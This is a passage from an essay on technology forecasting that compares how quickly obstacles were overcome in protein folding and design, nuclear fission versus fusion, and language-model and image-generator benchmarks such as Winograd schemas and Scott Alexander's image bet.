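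The prediction problem was solved slowly, with AlphaFold 2 arriving 39 years after Drexler's 1981 paper. But the first target, a protein designed from scratch, was reached within six years of that paper. Prediction was therefore never a prerequisite for design, although it later became a powerful tool for it. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry recognised both, with half going to Baker for design and half to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind for prediction. *Levinthal's paradox* reports that the Nobel committee's scientific background still cited Levinthal to convey the scale of the problem.

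### The machines that did not follow

Drexler's larger target, advanced molecular machinery, hasn't arrived. He wrote in 1981 that anyone who thought it infeasible had to maintain one of three things: that protein design would remain infeasible, that complex machines can't be made of proteins, or that protein machines can't build a second generation out of tougher materials. Folding mattered only to the first claim, and even there his fallback was to develop another kind of chain that coils more predictably. Cells are good evidence against the second claim. The third is undecided because nobody has built that second generation of machines.

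Chemists who doubted Drexler had other reasons. *Critique of Nanotechnology* (Garfinkel, 1990) collected objections from scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The chemist Robert Silbey pointed out that molecules vibrate and bend, so they won't behave like rigid machine parts. Garfinkel argued that a robot arm could easily pick up a single atom but would struggle to release it. Drexler answered that all machines vibrate, and that his arms would hold specialised tools and add small groups of atoms through ordinary chemical reactions. Solving protein folding doesn't resolve these objections, because they would also apply to an arm made of diamond.

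In online debates before AlphaFold 2, some biologists used folding to argue against the idea that a superintelligent AI could invent such machines. They said an atom-by-atom simulation of one would take decades, even on computers vastly faster than any that existed. That may be true, but AlphaFold 2 showed that a program can predict a protein's shape without simulating its atoms. The sceptics were still right that knowing the shapes of proteins does not by itself produce a working machine.

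Advocates of molecular nanotechnology still describe it as a future technology. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence could probably work out how to build it, but acknowledges "large engineering challenges". One of its examples is an artificial red blood cell that would let a person go about four hours without breathing, which Robert Freitas designed on paper in 1998 and nobody has built. A commenter in the discussion *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* thinks that Drexler underestimated how much basic science remained to be done, partly because atoms can form only a limited range of shapes at that scale. The unfinished science seems to explain the delay better than the difficulty of predicting how proteins fold.

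### What a structure leaves out

AlphaFold 2 answered one of several questions that people had grouped as "the protein folding problem", namely what final shape a protein takes. *Protein folds vs. protein folding* (Chen, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes that shape from the process of reaching it. Someone studying a disease in which proteins misfold may care more about the process, because the misfolding can start partway through.

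Many proteins change shape as they work, but AlphaFold 2 usually gives only one shape. Newer programs predict a range. BioEmu, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, can generate thousands of shapes an hour on one graphics processor. Its stability predictions are off by about 1 kilocalorie per mole and, by the formula above, an error that size changes the predicted ratio between two shapes by a factor of about five.

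Predicting how a protein binds to other molecules is a separate problem from predicting its structure, and the more important one for drug discovery. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. In 2025 the chemists Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested whether the predictions of AlphaFold 3 and similar programs followed the physics of binding. They changed the amino acids in a binding site so that the molecule should no longer stick there, or even fit. The programs often put it in the same place anyway, which suggests that their predictions were partly based on memorized examples. This is a serious weakness in the search for new kinds of drugs.

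Designing new proteins to bind a target has gone much better. In January 2025 Baker's group reported small designed proteins that block toxins from snake venom, and most of the mice given them survived a lethal dose. BindCraft, a program published that August, adjusts a sequence until AlphaFold 2 predicts that the resulting protein will bind the target. On average, 46% of the designs tested in the laboratory did so. Solving prediction therefore helped protein design a great deal, although researchers could already design proteins before then.

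### Drugs

In 1989 the biotechnologist Kevin Ulmer told the Los Angeles Times that people would be able to make anything they wanted once they could join short chains of amino acids and work out how the result folds. Hopes were similar after 2020. According to Singularity University's *The Singularity Monthly*, AlphaFold had soon modelled over 200 million proteins, and since many drugs work by attaching to proteins, expectations for drug discovery were high.

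But knowing a protein's structure helps with only part of drug discovery. Researchers also have to choose a protein that matters in the disease and find a molecule that binds to it and to little else. The molecule then has to reach the right tissue, do no serious harm and make patients better. About nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials fail, mostly because they don't work well enough or turn out to be toxic. As with fusion, one well-known obstacle had drawn attention away from several others.

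Faster discovery also saves less time than it might seem. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, and the first five are spent finding a molecule and preparing it for trials. If those five years were cut to one, the whole process would still take eight. Doubling the success rate in trials from 10% to 20% would be a big improvement, but four in five candidates would still fail.

The drugs that have gone furthest depended little on AlphaFold. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib treats a fatal scarring of the lungs, and AI helped both to pick its target and to design the molecule. Laboratories had published a crystal structure of its target protein years before AlphaFold 2. In a trial of 71 patients published in June 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is promising, but the trial was too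 small and short to be conclusive. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that chemists found with the help of computer simulations of binding, succeeded in two large final-stage trials in December 2025. Its target also had a known structure.

Protein design produced an approved medicine sooner. In June 2022 South Korea approved SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine built on a protein particle that Baker's colleagues at the University of Washington had designed by computer before AlphaFold existed.

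DeepMind's parent company set up a drug company, Isomorphic Labs, in 2021 to build on AlphaFold. Hassabis, who runs it, had hoped to have drugs in human trials by the end of 2025. In January 2026, more than five years after AlphaFold 2's result at CASP, he said he expected the first trials by the end of that year.

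## Nuclear energy: why fission came within a decade and fusion did not

Fission releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei such as uranium, and fusion by joining light ones such as hydrogen. At first, every nuclear reaction that anyone could produce in a laboratory took far more energy to start than it released. Physicists overcame this obstacle in nine years for fission and in nearly seventy for fusion, and no one has yet built a fusion power station.

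### Rutherford's sum

On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that the energy from breaking down atoms was "a very poor kind of thing", and that anyone who expected a source of power from it was "talking moonshine". Today in Science History quotes these words from The Times's report the next day. Rutherford knew the subject well, having explained radioactivity as the disintegration of atoms in 1902 (Kragh, 2012, *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*). So he accepted that atoms contain energy but doubted that anyone could get more out than they put in.

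He was talking about reactions set off by a beam of protons (hydrogen nuclei), as the physics blog Backreaction (2011) points out. The beam came from a new accelerator that John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had built in his Cambridge laboratory. When a proton entered a lithium nucleus, the two formed a pair of helium nuclei and released about 17.3 million electronvolts (MeV). The proton itself carried about 0.5 MeV, so a hit returned 35 times what it cost. But only about one proton in a hundred million scored a hit. For the whole beam:

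energy out / energy in = 10⁻⁸ × 17.3 / 0.5 ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻⁷

The proton beam carried nearly three million times as much energy as the reactions released. More protons would not have helped, because they would have raised the energy put in and the energy released by the same proportion. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged, so they repel each other, and a proton in solid lithium nearly always loses its energy to electrons before it can react. Albert Einstein made much the same point in 1934, when he compared the process to shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds.

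### A particle with no charge

James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in the same laboratory in February 1932. It has no charge, so nuclei don't repel it and electrons don't slow it down. But physicists could make useful numbers of neutrons only by bombarding a target with charged particles, the inefficient process Rutherford had dismissed.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, read the report in The Times, and it irritated him. By his own account, he was crossing a street that autumn when he realised that an element which gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent on the idea in 1934.

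The idea changes the sum completely. Let k be the average number of further reactions that each reaction causes. If k is less than 1, one initial reaction leads to this many in total:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

If each reaction causes k more on average, one initial reaction leads to 10 reactions in total at k = 0.9 and 1,000 at k = 0.999. When k is 1 or more, only the fuel supply limits the total, so the energy used to produce the first neutron no longer matters. In Rutherford's reactions k was practically zero, because the helium nuclei they produced were charged, like the incoming particles, and soon stopped.

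Szilard didn't know which element would work, or whether any would. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium in 1934 but thought they had made new, heavier elements. Szilard looked elsewhere, and by December 21, 1938, he had so little hope left that he told the British Admiralty, which held his patent, not to bother maintaining it. A few days earlier in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out over Christmas that the uranium nucleus had split, releasing about 200 MeV. Szilard heard the news in January and asked the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

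Fermi, who had just moved to New York, called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility", and when a colleague asked what he meant, he said 10%. He did the experiments despite his doubts, and by the end of March 1939, teams in New York and Paris had found that a splitting uranium nucleus releases about two neutrons or more. One success doesn't refute a forecast of 10%, although inventors often misjudge their own progress, as Wilbur Wright did.

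On December 2, 1942, under the stands of a Chicago sports ground, Enrico Fermi's team started a chain reaction in a pile of uranium and more than 300 tonnes of graphite. It ran at half a watt. Rutherford's obstacle had therefore lasted just under nine years and three months, which counts as quick because it is about nine months short of ten years. On a narrower reading of his words, the obstacle counts as bypassed, since proton beams are still a hopeless source of power. The target took 18 years from the speech to reach, until a reactor in Idaho first generated electricity in December 1951.

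### How much Rutherford ruled out

Reports of Rutherford's speech differ. The version in The Times refers to "these atoms", which may mean just the ones he had been discussing. In Nature's report, which Backreaction quotes, he warned people who looked for power in atomic transmutations generally. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a cable printed in New Zealand two days later, went further, saying that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. It presented a remark about an inefficient beam as a general finding about atomic power, much as readers had made Newcomb's articles on flight sound more absolute than they were.

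John Jenkin, a historian of science, argues that Rutherford was well aware of what nuclear energy might lead to. Maurice Hankey, a senior British official, recalled after the event that Rutherford had privately advised him to keep an eye on the subject. Rutherford's public doubts went back at least to 1923, when a newspaper item, *The Power of the Atom*, described him as doubtful that people could tame the atom enough to make it do their work. Both accounts can be true, since he could have thought this unlikely and still wanted the government to watch the subject. Rutherford died in 1937, before the discovery of fission, so we don't know how quickly he would have changed his mind.

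Rutherford's calculation was correct for charged particles, and he gave no date. If he made a mistake, it was to apply a conclusion about protons to every way of transforming an atom, even though his own laboratory had discovered the neutron 19 months earlier.

### Density, temperature and time

Fusion has no such shortcut. The easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, whose nuclei fuse into helium and release a neutron and 17.6 MeV. Both nuclei are positively charged, so they repel each other, and the released neutron doesn't make other pairs fuse. Rutherford's calculation therefore applies in full to firing a beam of deuterium at a tritium target.

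When all the fuel is heated into a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons, the energy that one particle loses passes to its neighbours. A nucleus can then go through many collisions before it fuses. Fusion therefore depends on how long the plasma keeps its heat.

John Lawson, an engineer at the British atomic laboratory at Harwell, worked out the requirement in December 1955. Take a plasma with n nuclei per cubic metre at temperature T, where τ (the confinement time) is roughly how long it takes to cool without heating. Ignoring the energy it loses as X-rays, each cubic metre gains and loses heat at these rates:

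gain = (n²/4)⟨σv⟩E_α

loss = 3nT/τ

⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei react at that temperature. E_α is 3.5 MeV, the energy of the helium nucleus, which stays in the plasma while the neutron escapes with the rest. The plasma heats itself, or ignites, when the gain is at least as large as the loss, which means:

nτ ≥ 12T / (⟨σv⟩E_α)

At about 170 million degrees, the right-hand side is roughly 2 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre. A machine that holds the plasma with magnets might reach 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far thinner than air, and would have to keep the heat in for two seconds. A laser can crush a pellet of fuel to 10³¹ nuclei per cubic metre, and at that density 20 trillionths of a second would be enough in the ideal case.

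*Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) compares decades of experiments with this standard. Its update, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025), warns that density and time can make up for each other but neither can make up for a low temperature. People often multiply all three into one number, the triple product, which hides this limit. The American experiment MagLIF achieved a triple product that looks high enough to break even, but its plasma was several times too cold.

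The usual measure of success is gain, the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. According to Wurzel and Hsu, Lawson thought a useful reactor needed a gain of 2. He called the conditions for such a reactor "very severe".

### From the first promises to ignition

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In January 1958 Cockcroft, whose accelerator had prompted Rutherford's remark, announced that he was 90% certain a British machine called ZETA had produced fusion by heating its plasma. His colleagues withdrew the claim within months. The neutrons they had detected came from a few particles that the machine had accelerated, and the rest of the plasma was much too cool to fuse.

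Soviet physicists did better in the 1960s with the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber surrounded by magnets, and most large magnetic fusion machines since then have used this design. Others tried lasers. Kim Budil, director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that the laboratory's John Nuckolls had estimated, using only simple one-dimensional simulations, that about 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough for ignition. Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF) aimed to reach ignition by 2012 but did so only in 2022, using about 2,000 times as much laser energy as Nuckolls had estimated.

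| Date | Machine | Fusion output | Energy or power delivered | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | JET (tokamak, UK) | 16 MW | About 25 MW | About 0.65 |
| August 2021 | NIF (laser, US) | 1.35 MJ | 1.9 MJ | 0.7 |
| December 2022 | NIF | 3.15 MJ | 2.05 MJ | 1.54 |
| 2023 | JET | 69 MJ | About 190 MJ | 0.37 |
| April 2025 | NIF | 8.6 MJ | About 2.05 MJ | About 4.2 |

No magnetic machine has reached a gain of 1, and JET's 1997 gain is still the best for a tokamak. JET set a record in 2023 for the total energy from one experiment, but the team was practising long pulses for a bigger machine and wasn't trying to raise the gain.

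The shot of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025) took place on December 5, 2022. For the first time, a controlled fusion experiment released more energy than the laser had delivered. But the laser drew about 300 MJ of electricity, according to Notebookcheck, so the fusion energy was only about 1% of what came in from the grid. It was also heat, of which a power station turns perhaps 40% into electricity. A laser power plant can run itself only if:

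gain × laser efficiency × 0.4 > 1

NIF's laser is about 0.7% efficient, so a power plant using it would need a gain of about 370 just to run itself, with no electricity left to sell. A plant with a modern laser at 15% efficiency would need a gain of 17 to run itself, and about 67 to use no more than a quarter of its own output.

NIF passed Lawson's figure of 2 by May 2024, 68 years after his report. In March 2026, Evangelista (2026) still gave 8.6 MJ as the record yield in *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities*. Brunton (2026), the facility's director, reported in *National Ignition Facility Update* that damage to the optics had by then forced him to limit the laser to 1.9 MJ while technicians refurbished the 32 worst of its 192 beamlines. An upgrade due in 2032 would add laser glass in empty slots to raise the laser's energy to 2.6 MJ, which Lawrence Livermore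 National Laboratory (2026) expects to make yields of more than 30 MJ possible. Even 30 MJ would be about a tenth of the electricity that the 2022 shot used.

### The machines of late 2026

The largest magnetic fusion machine is ITER, a tokamak that 35 nations are building in southern France. It should produce 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, a gain of 10, for at least 400 seconds. It won't generate electricity, and World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) says it may need another 300 MW of electricity to operate. With a turbine attached, it would generate about 200 MW of electricity, which wouldn't be enough to run it.

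Construction of ITER has gone well lately. The crew installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core in July, almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They lowered the seventh into place on November 25 and 26, with less than 5 cm to spare on either side. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the last two should follow by spring or early summer 2027.

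But the crew is ahead only of a 2024 schedule that moved everything back. ITER's managers originally planned its first plasma for 2018, then 2025. ITER (2024) now plans to begin research in 2034 and to use deuterium and tritium from 2039. ITER's head, Pietro Barabaschi, told reporters that earlier planning had been "too optimistic", according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. He put the extra cost of the delay at €5 billion.

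Private companies hope to be quicker with smaller machines. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is building a tokamak called SPARC near Boston. In January the company's chief executive expected SPARC to be nearly complete by the end of 2026 and to make its first plasma in 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Fusion Energy Base reports his estimate that SPARC is about 80% built and that construction will finish in early to mid 2027. If SPARC then reaches a gain above 1, it will be the first magnetic fusion machine to do so.

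Others are further behind. Pacific Fusion broke ground on its research campus in New Mexico in August 2026, according to the US nuclear weapons agency, NNSA (2026). That October, General Fusion of Canada announced a "world first" after heating a plasma past about 12 million degrees (MindLounge, *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant*, 2026). That is less than a tenth of the temperature in the Lawson example above.

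### What a power plant still needs

A laser fusion plant would need shots with a gain above 1 far more often than NIF, which produced eight between December 2022 and the spring of 2025. A plant that supplies a gigawatt of electricity needs about 2.5 gigawatts of heat. If each shot released 250 MJ, about 29 times the record, the plant would have to fire ten times a second, continuously, and would use 36,000 fuel targets an hour. At $50 a megawatt-hour, it would earn $50,000 an hour, or about $1.40 a target, which would have to cover the target and all other expenses. NIF's precision-made targets cost thousands of dollars or more each.

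Magnetic plants avoid this problem but share the others. The neutrons carry four-fifths of the energy, knock atoms in the chamber wall out of place, and make the wall radioactive. No existing neutron source can test materials at the full dose they would receive in a power plant, so engineers don't know how often they would have to replace the wall.

Tritium is scarce as well. It decays with a half-life of about 12 years, and the world's civilian stock is a few tens of kilograms, mostly from Canadian fission reactors. A plant with 2.5 gigawatts of fusion power would burn about 140 kilograms a year. The plant would have to make its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into helium and tritium when it absorbs a neutron. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, and some neutrons always escape. To make up the loss, designers add beryllium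 or lead, which can release two neutrons when a fast one hits. Engineers have never run such a system at full scale.

### Would anyone buy one?

The most serious criticism of fusion is that nobody would want a fusion reactor even if the programme produced one that worked. Lawrence Lidsky, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT who had spent years on fusion research, made this argument in "The Trouble with Fusion", published in the university's magazine, Technology Review, in October 1983.

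His case is strongest as a comparison with fission. Both kinds of plant make heat to drive the same sort of turbine. Fuel is already a small part of the cost of fission power, so cheap fuel from seawater would save little, and whether fusion can compete depends on the cost and reliability of the machine. A fission reactor's fuel sits in thin rods, and the water flowing between them carries off a lot of heat from a small space. In a fusion reactor, all the energy has to pass out through the wall around the plasma. The machine is therefore complicated and large for its power, and robots have to do the repairs because neutrons from the reaction make it radioactive.

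ITER's vacuum vessel will weigh about 5,200 tonnes before the internal parts go in, and the reactor is designed to produce 500 MW of heat. The pressure vessel of a large modern fission reactor weighs about 500 tonnes and holds a core that produces about 4,500 MW of heat. ITER's vessel therefore uses roughly 90 times as much metal per megawatt, although ITER is an experiment and was not designed to be cheap.

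Stronger magnets solve part of this problem. Other things being equal, the fusion power in each cubic metre of a tokamak rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field. SPARC's field is about 12 tesla and ITER's is 5.3, so SPARC would produce about 26 times as much power per cubic metre. But a smaller machine with the same output sends more neutrons through each square metre of wall, which makes the materials problem worse. Lidsky's price comparison also leaves out some of fusion's advantages, such as the impossibility of a runaway chain reaction.

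Lidsky had assumed that the physics would work, so the 2022 ignition shot does not affect his argument. The obstacle he named was building a fusion plant that a utility would choose to buy, and after 43 years no one has done so.

### The plan that nobody paid for

Fusion researchers often reply that governments never gave them the funding they asked for. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan for magnetic fusion with several levels of funding. In the plan, the most generous level led to a demonstration power plant by 1990, and a moderate level led to one by 2005. The lowest level, which roughly continued existing spending, never led to one. Congress passed a law in 1980 that aimed for a demonstration plant around the end of the century, but it didn't provide the money. By the late 1980s, American spending had fallen below even the lowest level in the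 plan.

This is a fair defence against the joke that fusion is always thirty years away, because the forecasts depended on funding that never came. But we can't infer that the plan would have worked, because its dates came from people who wanted the money and had not yet met many of the difficulties. NIF was funded, from the nuclear weapons budget, and still reached ignition ten years late. ITER has a budget of tens of billions of euros, and the start of its research has slipped by 16 years. More money would probably have brought ignition sooner, but it would have done less to answer Lidsky's objection, because generous development funding doesn't in itself make an expensive plant cheaper to build.

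### Why one was quick

Fission needed one discovery, that uranium splits and releases neutrons. After that, physicists mostly had to raise a single number, k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. A chain reaction sustains itself once k reaches 1, and they could measure k long before then. A test pile at Columbia University in September 1941 implied that even an infinitely large pile of that design would have a k of only 0.87. By the summer of 1942, purer materials and a better layout had raised the figure to just above 1, so Fermi's team knew that a big enough pile would work. The tests took weeks and used graphite bricks stacked by hand at room temperature. The US government's first contribution, approved in 1939, was $6,000.

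Fusion needs the right density, temperature and confinement time simultaneously. A practical power plant also needs a durable reactor wall, a supply of tritium and a competitive price. Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the others. Fermi could correct a mistake in his next fission pile the following month, but each major fusion test requires a new machine that takes a decade or more to build. Researchers may have to settle its design before they have learned much from the previous one.

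The war also helped, though less than people often assume. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, but most of that paid for factories to make bomb material, and the Chicago pile was built near the start of the project. In peacetime, Fermi's group might well have needed another year or two, and Rutherford's obstacle would then have counted as slow to overcome.

In 1933, no forecaster could have known that uranium would sustain the chain reaction Szilard wanted. But a careful reader could have noticed, as Szilard did, that Rutherford's argument applied only to charged particles. By April 1939 the favourable signs were all public, including the cheap experiments and the single number to improve. War was likely by then, but a forecaster could not have foreseen the size of the American effort.

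For fusion, Lawson's formula showed in 1955 how demanding the conditions were, and the difficulties with neutrons and tritium followed from the choice of fuel. The machines were also visibly getting bigger and slower to build. As Nuckolls's estimate shows, people couldn't predict how much worse real plasmas would behave than simple models suggested. They couldn't predict the budgets either.

The size of the shortfall would have been a poor guide to when each technology would arrive. Rutherford's proton beam fell short by a factor of about three million, and ZETA's triple product was also too low, by a factor of roughly a million or more. A new kind of reaction made the shortfall for fission irrelevant, while fusion researchers had to close theirs by building a series of better machines.

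## Tasks that language models were said to be unable to do

AI researchers have no single number that shows how close they are to human-level AI, as Fermi's team had for a working reactor, so many of them judge the distance by what current systems get wrong. At a conference in 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky heard a panel of prominent researchers mostly agree that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years.

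Yudkowsky recalls that the panel was silent before giving two tentative answers. One was a robot that could empty a dishwasher and put away the dishes without breaking any. The other was a high score on the pronoun puzzles called Winograd schemas. A recent result had been between 50% and 60%, and the panellist who gave this answer felt confident that no technique would reach 80 or 90% within two years. Yudkowsky doesn't name the conference but says Demis Hassabis was there. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, gives the programme of a meeting that fits, with Hassabis on a panel about human-level AI on January 7 and Yudkowsky among the guests.

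Yudkowsky thought the silence was revealing. He argued that anyone who knows enough to rule out human-level AI for decades should be able to name easier things that won't happen within two years. That doesn't quite follow. Suppose human-level AI requires 20 separate feats, and researchers have a 10% chance of achieving each one within two years. An expert can't be very confident in ruling out any single feat, and should expect researchers to achieve about two of them. But the chance that they achieve all 20 is at most 10%, and far lower unless the successes tend to occur together.

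His question also tends to pick out borderline cases, because the least impressive feat that an expert is willing to rule out is bound to be near the limit of what is possible. We shouldn't be surprised if a model manages it soon afterwards.

### The trophy and the suitcase

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" means the trophy, but if "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase. Since the two sentences are otherwise identical, a rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets one right and the other wrong. A test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so guessing scores 50%, while people score about 95%.

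The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a better measure of understanding than the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) tells its history and is the source of most of the dates below. The 2018 score comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023).

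| Date | Test | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2016 | 60 similar pronoun problems, in the only competition ever held | 58% |
| 2018 | The original schemas | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | The original schemas | 72.5% |
| June 2019 | A reworded version of the task | 89.0% |
| November 2019 | The original schemas | 90.1% |

If the panel was the one in January 2017, the panellist's forecast was correct, because the two years ended in January 2019, about five months before any system passed 80%. The obstacle still counts as one that was overcome quickly, since it lasted two years and five months.

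The systems that succeeded were language models trained first on a large amount of ordinary text and then on puzzles of the same kind. For the November result, researchers used about 44,000 puzzles that they had paid online workers to write.

Levesque meant the test to detect common sense, but its makers don't think the programs that did well on it have common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for the puzzles "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Another researcher, Ed Hovy, told the organisers that a smart graduate student would probably crack the test, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he reached 72.5%. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Gary Marcus, conclude that Hofstadter and Hovy were right and that common sense remained a major unsolved problem.

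Some of the puzzles were too easy. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees, so word association is enough to find the answer. But only 37 of the 273 sentences in the usual test set have this flaw. A system that scores 90.1% gets 246 right, and even if those include all 37 easy ones, it has solved 209 of the other 236, or 89%. A more serious worry is that systems had seen the answers, or very similar puzzles, during training. When other researchers corrected for this and for loose scoring, the scores dropped considerably.

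### Two lists of failures

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known critic of language models, has named more tasks that they supposedly couldn't do than anyone else in the field. His January 2020 article in The Gradient, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, listed mistakes by GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that continues whatever text a user gives it. When a prompt described two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It continued "I grew up in Hamburg. I speak fluent" with "English". Marcus concluded that "it is time to consider investing in different approaches", because GPT-2 still couldn't follow who did what to whom despite having every advantage of data and computing power.

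OpenAI released a much larger model, GPT-3, that summer. It didn't give Marcus and Davis access, so a colleague who had access ran about 150 of their examples. They published six of the failures that August in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half. A third came from a 1972 thesis. Penny tells Janet not to buy Jack a top because he already has one, and the story should continue with Jack making Janet take the new one back. Marcus and Davis noted that AI still couldn't do this nearly 50 years later.

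Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, tried both lists on a newer version of GPT-3 in June 2022 and reported the results in *My Bet*. The new model got between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed right, depending on how strictly the answers are marked. It got four of the six published GPT-3 failures right, and half of another, about the lawyer who considers wearing a bathing suit to court. It still failed the prompt about Jack's top. One of Alexander's readers gave all 15 prompts to GPT-4 when it came out in March 2023, and it answered them all correctly. The failures on the second list therefore lasted at most two years and seven months from publication.

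Davis pointed out that Alexander retested only the questions the older model had failed, so he couldn't see whether any other answers had got worse. Retesting only failures also makes progress look larger than it is, because language models choose their words partly at random. Marcus had found that GPT-2's answers to the same question varied wildly. If a model gets each question right half the time, it will correctly answer about half of its failed questions when asked again, even though it hasn't changed. When Davis reran the full set on the newer GPT-3, he found fewer absurd answers and some new correct ones, but also some answers that had got worse, and much less improvement overall than Alexander's six prompts suggested.

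Luck can't explain GPT-4's perfect score, though. Even a model with a 70% chance on each question would get all 15 right only about once in 200 attempts. Either GPT-4 was much better at such questions or it had learned these particular questions.

### A bet about pictures

Alexander had also seen DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, mix up the details of prompts. When asked for a fox wearing lipstick in an astronaut's arms, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. He expected such problems to go away within months. A reader, Vitor, replied that they reflected a fundamental lack in these systems, which had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving them might take human-level AI. In June 2022 the two bet $100 on who was right.

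The terms were unusually clear. On June 1, 2025, the best available image generator would make ten pictures for each of five prompts:

- a stained glass picture in which a raven with a key in its mouth sits on the shoulder of a woman in a library
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
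- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle disputes.

Three months later, Alexander announced that he had won, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. He counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct. After his readers protested, staff at Surge, a data-labelling company, judged the pictures and accepted only the cat, since the llama's bell looked more like a globe and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the later results, including his December 2024 count of three correct prompts for Imagen 3. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* counted four.

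| Date | Image generator | Correct prompts out of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 or 4 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 |

Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. The obstacle Vitor described had lasted between two and a half and three years, and overcoming it did not require human-level AI.

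The bet was easier to win than it sounds, because one good picture in ten was enough. If a generator gets a scene right a fraction p of the time, its chance of at least one success in ten is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

At p = 0.2 this comes to 89%, so a generator that is wrong four times out of five would win the whole bet about 99% of the time. But ChatGPT got all five right on the first try. A generator with p = 0.2 would do that about once in 3,000 attempts, so ChatGPT must have been far more reliable.

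Alexander then asked for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. ChatGPT still couldn't get everything right. This prompt was new, while the other five had been online for three years, but it also had more details to keep track of, so we can't tell which difference caused the errors.

### What the examples were examples of

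Marcus replied to Alexander in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* within days of the retest. He agreed that newer models were more likely to get any given question right, but said his claim was about six general weaknesses, including reasoning about physical objects, living things and other people. He said that he and Davis could find new failures in all six whenever they liked, and that the published examples were a small sample, so fixing them left the weaknesses in place. He thought the models had only learned from more text and still had no working model of how things happen in the world.

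His best argument is that a system may be able to answer nearly everything and still not be reliable enough for medical advice. He and Davis had already conceded that a user could often reword a question until GPT-3 got it right. When they set out the juice story as a multiple-choice question about safe and dangerous mixtures, it correctly chose "safe". But a user who doesn't know the answer can't know which wording to use.

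The psychologist Steven Pinker defended the examples on other grounds, as tests of the scientific hypothesis that human language works the way GPT-3 does, rather than as benchmarks or long-term bets. GPT-3 learned from half a trillion words, equivalent to about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get fairly good at language in three years. This is a sound argument about people, but it gives no reason to expect machines to keep failing, and Pinker himself pointed out that aeroplanes outdo birds by working differently.

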